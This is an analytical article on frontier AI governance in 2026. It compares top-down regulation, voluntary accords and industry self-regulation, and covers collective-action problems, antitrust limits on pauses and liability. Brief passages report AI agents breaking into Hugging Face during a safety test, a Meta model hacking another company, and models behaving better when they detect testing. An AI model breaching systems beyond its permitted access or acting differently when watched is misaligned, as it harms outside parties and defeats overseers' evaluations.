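# Top-down regulation and decentralised safety initiatives for AI: arguments, coordination costs and evidence

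## What the two approaches are

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Much of it falls to the frontier developers, the few companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, guard it against theft, monitor how it behaves in use, or withhold it. Each of these steps takes money and time that a rival could spend on a better product. There are two broad ways to get companies to take them anyway. A government can require the steps by law, or the companies can organise them among themselves.

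Top-down regulation, also called statutory regulation, consists of duties that a legislature or public agency imposes and backs with legal penalties. *Achieving Regulatory Excellence* (2016), a book about public regulators, describes a regulation more briefly as "a rule backed up by consequences". A decentralised safety initiative is a safety measure that independent developers, researchers or evaluators adopt and coordinate without being legally required to. Such initiatives range from a test that two companies agree to run on each other's models to an industry association with a staff and a rulebook.

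### A scale of arrangements

Few arrangements are purely top-down or purely decentralised. Ogus (1997), in the encyclopedia survey *Self-Regulation*, uses the term for many institutions that lie between government regulation and unconstrained individual behaviour. For AI, we can usefully distinguish six positions, from the loosest to the strictest.

A company policy binds only the company that writes it, and that company can change it. In AI, such a policy is usually a safety framework, a published plan that sets out which risks the developer tests for and what it does when a model passes a threshold. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) provides for regular risk reports and outside reviewers. Anthropic (2026) calls it a "voluntary framework".

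Under a shared voluntary standard, several companies make the same promise, but nobody can penalise a company that breaks it. One example is the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

Self-regulation, in which an industry writes rules for its own members, is stronger when breaking the rules brings sanctions such as a fine, expulsion or loss of market access. The closest example in AI is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that their model is FINRA, the private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine them or bar them from the trade.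 Without similar powers, an AI authority could set only shared voluntary standards.

FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. This is supervised self-regulation, in which a public agency approves the industry body's rules and can overrule it. The three AI companies plan to start without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Google has also proposed a Federal AI Regulation Organization, which the industry would fund and the government would supervise, according to *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026). Developers would self-certify to this organization before releasing a significantly more capable model.

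Under a statute with inspection, the legislature imposes a duty on the company and an outsider has the right to check compliance. A bipartisan draft in the US House of Representatives, the Great American AI Act of June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

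Licensing before release is the strictest of the six, because a company cannot release a model until the regulator approves it. Microsoft proposed it in 2023, in a plan for a new regulator that would license both the most capable models and the data centres used to train them. Anthropic's more recent proposal is similar but a little looser. As Pielemeier and colleagues summarise it, a new agency could test frontier models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have been working on a blocking power too. If the agency is too slow or short of staff to act, a company can release its model under a blocking power but not under a licensing requirement.

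### Who writes the rules and who enforces them

A single scale hides the fact that two things vary along it. Ogus uses two scales instead. One measures autonomy from government, from rules private to a firm up to rules that a minister or public authority must approve, with arrangements in between where representatives of the public take part but do not decide. The other measures legal force. At its strong end are binding rules with legal penalties. Below them come codes that a company must follow unless it can show that something else works as well, then norms whose breach brings ostracism, and finally standards that are purely voluntary. The usual pairings look like this:

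| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|
| Individual company policy | The company | The company |
| Shared voluntary standard | Several companies, sometimes with a government's encouragement | Nobody, apart from public criticism |
| Self-regulation with sanctions | An industry body | The industry body |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, with an agency's approval | The industry body, with the agency behind it |
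| Statute with inspection | A legislature or agency | An agency and the courts |
| Licensing before release | A legislature or agency | An agency, which can refuse the licence |

The two approaches are often mixed. In American meat inspection, for example, companies write the detailed rules and the state enforces them. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes rules that the US Department of Agriculture issued in 1996 for meat and poultry plants. Each plant must work out what could contaminate its food at every stage, pick the points where it can control the danger, set its own limits for those points and keep records. The plant needs no advance approval for its plan, but inspectors can later read the plan and the records, take samples, and find the plant in violation.

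Massachusetts chose a weaker version for toxic chemicals. Its law requires heavy users to write a plan for cutting their use and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but does not require them to carry it out. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has experimented with using private auditors, including engineers who work for insurers, to check compliance with its rules on chemical accidents.

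A law that requires an AI developer to publish a safety framework and follow it would resemble the meat rules. Calling it either "government writing the safety rules" or "self-regulation" describes only half of it. A voluntary accord can also be mistaken for government regulation when a president signs it. The signature adds no enforcement, though it may make withdrawing more embarrassing for a company.

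Voluntary rules can also become law. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text of the September accord allows that its steps might later become law. Wong warns in *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* that legislators who turn industry rules into law may lock in priorities that suited the companies. If Wong is right, it matters who drafts a voluntary standard even while nobody enforces it.

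### Why companies may do too little on their own

Companies have their own reasons to be careful. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a food processor known for making people ill will not stay in business long. Ogus says a firm's internal quality standards need no legal force if suppliers compete, customers are well informed and nobody else is harmed. The argument for doing more, by law or by agreement, applies when those conditions fail.

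Suppose six companies of equal size can each take a safety measure that costs $10 million and cuts the whole industry's expected losses by $30 million. The whole industry benefits because an accident at one company also hurts the others, by frightening customers and prompting legislators to react. Each company's share of the saving is $30 million ÷ 6 = $5 million, so a company acting alone ends up $5 million worse off. If all six act, expected losses fall by 6 × $30 million = $180 million. Each company then gets back $30 million for its $10 million, a gain of $20 million.

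Each of the six companies does better by holding back, whatever the others do. When *k* of the other five have taken the measure, a company that holds back saves 5*k* and spends nothing. A company that joins them gets 5(*k* + 1) − 10, which is 5*k* − 5. Holding back is therefore always better by 5, even when all five others have taken the measure and the choice is between 25 and 20. So none acts, and each forgoes the 20. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all took a measure, but each does better by leaving it to the others.

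Anthropic has reasoned much like the company that pays 10 and gets back 5. It had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model was safe. When it dropped the pledge, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A company that simply wanted to move faster would say the same, so the statement is weak evidence about the real costs and benefits.

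In the example, any penalty above 5 for holding back reverses the choice, whether a regulator or an industry body collects it. Coordination cost is the time and money companies spend, the secrecy they give up and the legal risk they take on to reach, check and enforce an agreement. If it exceeds 20 per company, the agreement is not worth having.

So far the calculation has counted only the companies' own losses. External harm falls on anyone other than the company that caused it and that company's customers, such as a hospital whose computers go down in an attack that an AI model helped to carry out. If each company's safety measure also prevents 40 in expected harm to outsiders, no company's calculation changes, because no company bears that harm.

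Now suppose the measure costs 40 instead of 10. If all six companies take it, each pays 40 and gets back 30, a loss of 10. Even an industry body with honest members and perfect enforcement would reject it. Yet the measure would spare outsiders 6 × 40 = 240, at a net cost to the industry of only 60. Agreement among the companies can solve their collective-action problem, but it gives them no reason to count harm to anyone else. For that, somebody has to make the companies bear the outsiders' losses, through a legal duty, a tax or an award of damages. Coglianese and Lazer note that legal liability is sometimes too weak to do this by itself, especially for problems such as pollution.

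Critics of the September accord have made this argument about AI. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that the American people bear the costs of unsafe decisions by frontier developers, and called for legal liability and regulation. The example assumes, though, that somebody knows the figures of 30 and 40. A regulator may know them less well than the companies do, and could order a measure that costs more than it saves.

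### What it means to reduce harm

An arrangement reduces harm if fewer bad things happen than would have without it. The direct way to find out is to count accidents, injuries, deaths or tonnes of toxic emissions. The count has to be divided by a measure of activity, such as miles flown or hours worked, because an industry that doubles in size may have more accidents while becoming safer. It also needs a comparison, but comparing companies that join a scheme with those that don't can mislead. If the most careful companies join, they will have better records than the rest even if the scheme does nothing.

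These are outcome measures, whereas compliance measures record whether a company did what a rule or a promise required. Coglianese and Lazer divide a firm's activity into planning, acting and output, and point out that a regulator can aim a rule at any of the three. Harm occurs only at the output stage, so anyone who cites evidence about plans or actions must also argue that they affected the output.

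Kept promises are weak evidence because a company can promise what it already does. Rugaber and colleagues observed that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the September accord in some form, or had promised them before. A company can also change the promise. Once Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge to pause, it could no longer break it, and a tally of broken promises would not have counted the withdrawal as a failure. Published documents have a different weakness. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, welcomed the company's new risk reports and safety roadmap for their transparency but noted that these documents still rely largely on self-reporting.

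People still use such measures, with good reason, because some harms are very hard to count. Suppose a new law cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. That would be an enormous achievement, but the chance of ten years without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82 per cent to about 90 per cent, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. Coglianese and Lazer argue that the case for regulating plans is strongest where outcomes are costly to measure and firms differ or their technology keeps changing. Frontier AI appears to meet these conditions.

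A proxy for harm is acceptable if it rises and falls with the harm. Carbon dioxide is an easy case because a regulator can calculate a plant's emissions from its inputs without measuring them directly. Meat inspection shows how a proxy can fail. For decades, federal inspectors relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, a method known as "poke and sniff" that is poor at detecting the microbes that make people ill. For AI, candidates include reported incidents and the rate at which models misbehave in tests, but reported incidents can rise simply because companies have started reporting them.

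### The position in December 2026

At the federal level, the United States relies on the voluntary accord, whose signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Several states, including California and New York, have passed binding laws for frontier developers. The June House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act imposes legal duties on developers of general-purpose models and fines for breaking them.

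## The case for coordinating safety among independent developers

The case for letting developers coordinate safety among themselves starts from the premise that nobody knows enough about AI risks to write good central rules. If so, it may be better for several organisations to try different approaches and share what they find.

### Dispersed knowledge

In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), an essay against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that decisions should rest with the people on the spot. A planner needs facts that no single person has. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half-empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are vacant this month. Such facts have often changed by the time they reach a ministry.

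Knowledge of AI risks is scattered among many people and organisations. An engineer at one company may notice that a model behaves better when it detects a test, a security team elsewhere may see a new kind of misuse, and an academic may find a way around a model's safeguards. Any of these findings can go out of date with the next model. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) similarly argued that conventional regulation may work less well for AI because the technology moves fast and developers know far more about it than regulators do.

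The rest of Hayek's argument fits AI less well. In a market, prices carry scattered knowledge to those who need it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without having to know which mine has closed. Safety findings have no price. A company that learns its model can help someone break into a hospital's computers has a commercial reason to keep quiet, and rivals with the same problem learn nothing. So Hayek's argument gives us a reason to doubt a regulator's knowledge but no reason to expect that developers will pool theirs, and they have to deliberately build channels for sharing it.

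### Several centres of decision

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied how people manage shared resources without a market or a central authority. Her work is associated with polycentric governance, in which several decision-making centres are formally independent but take account of one another. Each can try its own rule, watch how its neighbours' rules work and copy the better ones. A mistake by one centre stays local instead of affecting everyone, as a mistake in a national rule would.

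Using different testing methods can make it more likely that at least one developer finds a shared flaw. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers' models have the same dangerous flaw and each testing method has a 20 per cent chance of missing it. If a regulator orders all five developers to use one method, there is a 20 per cent chance that all five flawed models pass. If each developer uses a different method and the methods fail independently, the chance that nobody finds the flaw is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent.

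If each developer tests only its own model and keeps the result to itself, however, the chance that at least one flawed model gets through is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent, much worse than under the single method. Variety helps only if the other four developers learn what one developer finds and act on it. Real testing methods also overlap, because the companies read the same papers and hire each other's staff, so the estimate of 0.03 per cent is far too low.

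Ostrom did not think that independent centres would cooperate well by default. *Governing the Commons* (1990) compared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some of which had lasted for centuries while others had collapsed. The ones that lasted tended to share eight features:

- It is clear who belongs and what they may use.
- The rules fit local conditions.
- Most people who live under the rules can help to change them.
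- The monitors are members or answer to members.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches.
- Members can settle disputes cheaply.
- The government lets them organise.
- Large systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

The inshore fishery at Alanya in Turkey had about a hundred fishers, who used to fight over the best spots. They listed every licensed fisher and a set of named fishing sites, spaced far enough apart that one net did not block another. Each September they drew lots for starting sites, and each day every boat moved one site along. Monitoring took almost no effort, because a fisher whose turn it was at a good site would arrive early and find any intruder.

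Case studies like this show that people can govern themselves without a central regulator. We can't use them to estimate how often such attempts succeed, because Ostrom did not choose the cases at random.

### The argument from concentrated power

The programmer and teacher Jeremy Howard applied several of these ideas to AI early on in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a response to a proposal to license the most capable models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool is harmless, just as a manufacturer can't guarantee that nobody will write a blackmail letter with its pen. A regulator who insisted on safe models would therefore have to keep the full versions from the public and allow only a restricted service. A few companies would then hold the most powerful technology in the world, and if one of them failed or misbehaved, nobody outside would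 have comparable tools to respond with. Howard also argues that the licensing board would become a target for regulatory capture, in which firms bend a regulator's decisions towards their own interests.

Howard still favours rules for high-risk uses, liability for people who misuse a model, and compulsory disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. Howard opposes only rules on development, arguing that a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. A 2026 incident undermines that distinction. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a standards body, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face during a safety test. Testing a model means running it, and in this case that was enough to affect another company.

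Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published on 10 August 2026, bases a theory of safety on the worry about concentration. It argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win even bad cases, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. In the same way, several frontier developers whose models have different values could check one another. On this view, the most dangerous thing a developer can do is train a powerful model and keep it to itself.

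Meta wants wide access, including openly released models. It also wants developers to give the government intermediate checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training) so that officials can repair weak systems before the public gets the finished version. Meta's independent directors are to approve its safety criteria for releases, and Zuckerberg suggests something similar for the whole industry. But according to the essay, any policy that delays American releases, even by a month, could add significant risk to the country's lead.

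The lawyer example works because both sides of a lawsuit do the same kind of work, but attack and defence are often less alike. In software, a tool that finds a vulnerability for an attacker also finds it for the owner, and Meta points out that Hugging Face used openly available models to patch vulnerabilities. With a new pathogen, the attacker needs only one success, while the defender needs a vaccine, factories and time. Zuckerberg concedes part of this in his essay, where he asks for tighter control of dangerous physical materials. He also says that defenders must always have more resources than attackers, but giving everyone the same model does not by itself produce that advantage.

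The essay also acknowledges that the balance could fail if a system that improves itself got a hundred times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. A developer with 5 per cent of the world's computing power would then have the equivalent of 500 units of computing power, against 95 for everyone else. Meta answers that several developers might reach this point at about the same time, and that companies committed to wide access should build enough computing capacity to keep up. The first answer is a hope about timing, and the second would require sustained coordination among competitors.

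Meta has an obvious interest in the conclusion. One critic told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that shared open systems help protect things like voting systems, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's system. Chan and Ortutay (2026) noted in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after a Meta model hacked another company. These points don't refute the argument, but the hacking is evidence against the idea that competing developers already keep one another safe.

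Both essays also stress the limits of national law. A statute in one country does not stop a developer in another, and nobody can recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once people have downloaded them. The point about weights is strong, but the one about foreign developers is weaker because a country can make safety a condition of selling there. OpenAI gave the example of the European Union's rules on hazardous substances, which made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder to sell in the EU. A voluntary agreement among American companies doesn't bind a Chinese developer or someone who has downloaded the weights either.

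### How developers coordinate

The main standing organisation is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement among members to share information. Very few details of how the sharing works are public, so outsiders cannot tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any led to fixes.

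Developers can also coordinate directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025 when each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. This can find problems that a company's own testers have stopped noticing, and it uses the variety of methods that the polycentric argument relies on. But the two companies tested only models that were already public, and a warning is more useful before release, when the developer can still hold the model back.

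Felstead describes other ways companies could cooperate. They could tell one another about accidents and near misses, so that they don't repeat each other's mistakes. They could also lend computing power for safety work, which would help smaller developers most, or build models together solely for trying out tests.

*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said in September 2026 that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks. The three companies are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would do more than the Forum does. According to 李, it would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. The planners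 had not decided whether it should run tests itself, since a US government centre already does some of this work.

Whether companies stick to such arrangements depends on what they stand to gain or lose. OpenAI argued in 2019 that companies cooperate more easily when they trust one another, when they share the benefits of safety and the damage from accidents, and when each loses little if a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself. A maker of USB connectors has no reason to depart from the standard, because its plugs would stop fitting. But an AI developer that skips a month of testing still has a working product and can release it a month earlier. AI companies therefore have more to gain by cheating, so their agreements need more checking.

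### What coordination costs

If every developer makes a separate agreement with every other, *n* developers need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. Each of the *n* has *n* − 1 partners, and dividing by two avoids counting each pair twice. If each also tests every other developer's model, there are twice as many tests as agreements. If the developers coordinate through a common body instead, each needs only one agreement, with that body.

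| Developers | Pairwise agreements | Tests, if each tests all the others | Links through a common body |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 15 | 30 | 6 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 20 |

In the earlier example, each of six companies gained $20 million if all six took a safety measure. Each company would have to reach and police five agreements, one with each of the others, and would lose the whole gain if each agreement cost $4 million. With twenty companies and the same gain for each, the limit would fall to about $1 million per agreement. The tests also have to be repeated for every important new model.

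This is why companies that begin with bilateral deals end up discussing a standards body. But a common body needs staff and money, and its members have to agree on a single text. It also brings back some of the danger that decentralisation was supposed to avoid, because a bad testing standard would mislead all its members at once. Members can limit that risk by treating the common tests as a minimum and continuing to run their own.

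The risk to secrecy is harder to quantify. A useful test of an unreleased model may show a rival what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale. Under pairwise testing, each of twenty developers exposes its secrets to nineteen competitors. If each competitor had a 2 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 32 per cent. Using a neutral body reduces the number of recipients to one, but it also gives thieves a single place to attack.

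Checking compliance is also difficult. Anyone can test a public model, but outsiders cannot easily see whether a company has run the tests it promised or stopped a training run. Verifying a pause would require access to data centres or to records of how the chips had been used. Howard objected that complete enforcement would mean monitoring personal computers, since people can link them over the internet to train a model. That objection applies to a ban on everyone, but a pause among a few companies with enormous data centres would need much less surveillance, provided nobody outside the group was close behind.

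### Antitrust law and the agreed pause

American antitrust law also creates a legal risk for developers who coordinate. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, without asking whether the agreement did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

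In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) thinks that joint testing and incident reports would probably survive an antitrust challenge. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees rule-of-reason treatment for many joint research contracts. Participants who notify the government can also limit their liability to actual damages, instead of the usual triple damages. Fear of a case may still deter companies. Felstead suggests that it may be why OpenAI and Anthropic limited their joint testing in 2025 to released models. Commercial secrecy would explain that choice equally well.

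An agreement between companies to pause is much harder to defend under antitrust law than an agreement to test each other's models, which produces information about safety. A pause withholds something that customers want, and a limit on output is a standard example of what the Sherman Act forbids. The 1993 statute doesn't help, because it excludes agreements that restrict what the participants sell.

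Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in 2023 in which one model's failure in a test for dangerous capabilities would lead every developer to pause similar work until it was safe to resume. Felstead goes through the four versions of it:

- **Voluntary pausing.** Each company decides for itself, under public pressure. There is little legal risk, because there is no agreement.
- **A contract to pause.** The risk is considerable, since a court could treat the contract as a plain limit on output.
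- **A shared auditor.** Each company signs separately with the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure anywhere. One company's failure would still suppress another's output, but independent and objective tests would give the companies an arguable case for the rule of reason.
- **A legal requirement.** Companies that pause because the law tells them to do not violate antitrust law.

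Two versions of a pause carry real legal risk, and in both, companies bind themselves without the state. The lawful alternatives are a pause that any company can abandon and a pause imposed by statute, so the decentralised approach may not work for this one measure without the government's help.

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government need not join the companies' talks but would have to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, citing the other leaders' same-day public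 replies to Amodei. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. To win, they will have to prove an actual agreement, because courts have held that competitors who merely react to one another do not break section 1. The companies will have to pay to defend the case even if they win.

Few people in Washington seem willing to grant a waiver. According to Huamani, Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which the most powerful companies in history should get one. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call it a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

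The antitrust experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) took a similar view in calmer terms. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted the agencies to give guidance. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the law allows safety benefits to offset a loss of competition, and cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected public safety as a defence of professional engineers' ban on competitive bidding.

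Guidance would be quicker to get than a statute. The US antitrust agencies had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors until they withdrew them in December 2024, and a company can still ask the Justice Department for its view of a particular plan. But guidance does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. Guidance would help most with joint testing, where the law is already fairly permissive, and least with a pause in development.

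### Whether frontier developers can watch one another

Ostrom limited *Governing the Commons* to resources inside one country that 50 to 15,000 people depend on. Frontier developers are far fewer than that, which should make cooperation easier. If only numbers mattered, they would be excellent candidates for self-government. They also know one another, deal with one another repeatedly and employ people who can judge a rival's safety work.

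The membership boundary is less satisfactory. Felstead's list of Forum members includes neither SpaceXAI nor any Chinese company, and the planned standards authority has not settled who will belong. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models will probably fall outside the authority's first round of assessments, although it could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will be unable to help write the standards. Shutting them out of that work would break Ostrom's condition that the people who live under the rules can help to change them. If those developers were left out altogether, the members would bear the burden of taking care while others caught up.

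AI developers can't monitor each other as easily as the fishers at Alanya, who could see an intruder's boat. A developer can see a rival's released products but not its training runs or the models it uses internally. Independent auditors could check some of this if they had enough access.

Graduated sanctions also do not suit every breach of AI safety rules. A light penalty for a first breach makes sense when the village loses only a morning's catch, because the offender can learn and the fish recover. It suits late incident reports and skipped tests, but not a release that could cause a catastrophe, since the first breach may be the one that causes it. The fishers also suffered most of the harm from their own disorder, while much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside any group the developers form.

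The condition of bounded membership fails almost completely for open-weight models, because anyone with suitable hardware can alter a published model and remove its safeguards. Coordinating a thousand such users would require 499,500 pairwise agreements, or a thousand links to a common body that has no list of their names. Developers can still coordinate before publication by testing what malicious users could do with a model and agreeing on what not to release. After publication, protection depends on better defences and on the law that applies to the model's users.

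## The case for statutory regulation

The case for statutory regulation starts with the harm that developers do not pay for. As the example of the six companies showed, even an agreement that every company keeps gives them no reason to prevent harm to outsiders, whereas a legal duty can give them one.

The harm to outsiders could be very large. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) noted that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did little economic damage. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's worry, not a measured forecast, but most victims of such an attack would have no dealings with the developer.

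Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that delays a release for tests gives its rivals time to win its customers. Amodei calls this a race to the bottom, but he also believes in a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that recruits and customers notice, but it is less likely to work for an expensive test of an unreleased model, which few outsiders hear about.

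Outsiders also struggle to check what companies say about safety. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups wrote to the US Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had any meaningful insight into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own commitments. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, as some banks do with government supervisors. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors have an effect only because they are backed by serious government penalties. Companies can also withdraw access that they grant voluntarily. A statute can make that access a legal right, punish false statements and protect employees who report problems.

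A voluntary scheme binds only the companies that join. Elon Musk's xAI, for example, has stayed out of the Frontier Model Forum, where membership is not mandatory, as Lawfare points out. The companies with the most reason to stay out are those that would have to change most, so a voluntary scheme tends to miss the greatest risks. Third Way, an American think tank, wants mandatory review for any company that releases a frontier model in the United States.

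These arguments support some form of legal compulsion, but they don't show that a regulator would choose good rules, or that the law should rely on a regulator at all.

### Liability or safety rules

The law can instead hold companies liable, making them pay for harm after it happens. Liability needs no inspectors or technical standards, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, compared liability with rules that companies must follow before any harm occurs. He identified four factors that determine which works better.

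One factor in choosing between liability and regulation is who knows more about the risk. Liability works better when companies know more than officials, because it lets each company choose its own precautions, while a badly informed regulator may demand too much or too little. A frontier developer knows far more than any official about how it trained a model and what its tests found, which generally favours liability. But a government may know more about how terrorists operate, and an agency that receives incident reports from every developer can notice a pattern that each company has seen only once.

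Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that it could not pay for. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $300 billion in damage, and a precaution costing $1 billion would halve that chance. The precaution is worth taking, because it prevents 0.5% × $300 billion = $1.5 billion in expected harm. But a court cannot collect more than the company has, so the precaution reduces the company's expected bill by only 0.5% × $50 billion = $0.25 billion, and the company saves money by skipping it. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the limit of the policy, and insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to set a price. The problem does not arise for smaller harms that a large developer can pay for, such as a faulty product that costs customers a few million dollars.

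Liability also deters less when victims are unlikely to sue. They may not know who harmed them, or each may have lost too little to hire a lawyer. Hugging Face knows whose agents broke into its systems, but a hospital attacked by criminals may never learn which model they used. Even if it does, a court may hold the criminals responsible and not the developer. If victims won only half the cases they should, the company in the example would save $0.125 billion by taking its $1 billion precaution.

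The last factor is the cost of running each system. Shavell elsewhere lists the costs of liability as legal services, litigants' time and the operating costs of the courts. Most of these arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to pay its staff, and companies have to file reports, even in a year when nothing goes wrong. This normally favours liability, but the advantage is small for frontier AI because there are so few developers to supervise.

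Knowledge and running costs favour liability, but the limits on what a company can pay and the difficulty of suing favour regulation. The size of the harm matters most, because liability cannot make a developer pay more than it has, and a catastrophe could cause damage far beyond that amount.

In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone. Regulation sets a minimum that applies even to companies that expect to escape a lawsuit. Liability then gives companies a reason to do more than the minimum when they know their own product is unusually dangerous. This works only if companies that obey the rules can still be sued. Anthropic's proposal for federal law meets that condition, since compliance would not by itself protect a developer from claims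 under state law.

### Why developers asked for binding rules

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argues that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the dangers of AI would take or how to test for them, so detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the worst risks. Anthropic therefore supported lighter laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thinks the risks have since become clear, especially after Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could threaten computer security. He now wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that would require testing and could block or reverse a release.

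Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes rules for any developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and that either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a developer would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted results and publish a review.

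If a developer broke the rules, the agency could seek fines or bar it from releasing more models until it had corrected the violation. In extreme cases, the agency could restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests several ways to prevent the agency from abusing these powers. The agency might have to go to court for each remedy, or be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe.

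In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators whatever other companies did, and called on governments to require the same of them. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is how a company in a collective-action problem would reason. In November he added two principles to his earlier demands for risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. He wants legislation to pace frontier development in general, and to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

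OpenAI changed its position more sharply. Fortune (2025) reported that in March 2025 the company wanted a voluntary federal scheme and asked the federal government to override state AI laws. By July 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was praising the laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. Lehane calls OpenAI's strategy "reverse federalism", in which states pass similar laws until these amount to a national standard that Congress can adopt. He wants each law to require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He would leave national security and highly technical reviews to federal experts, led by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre.

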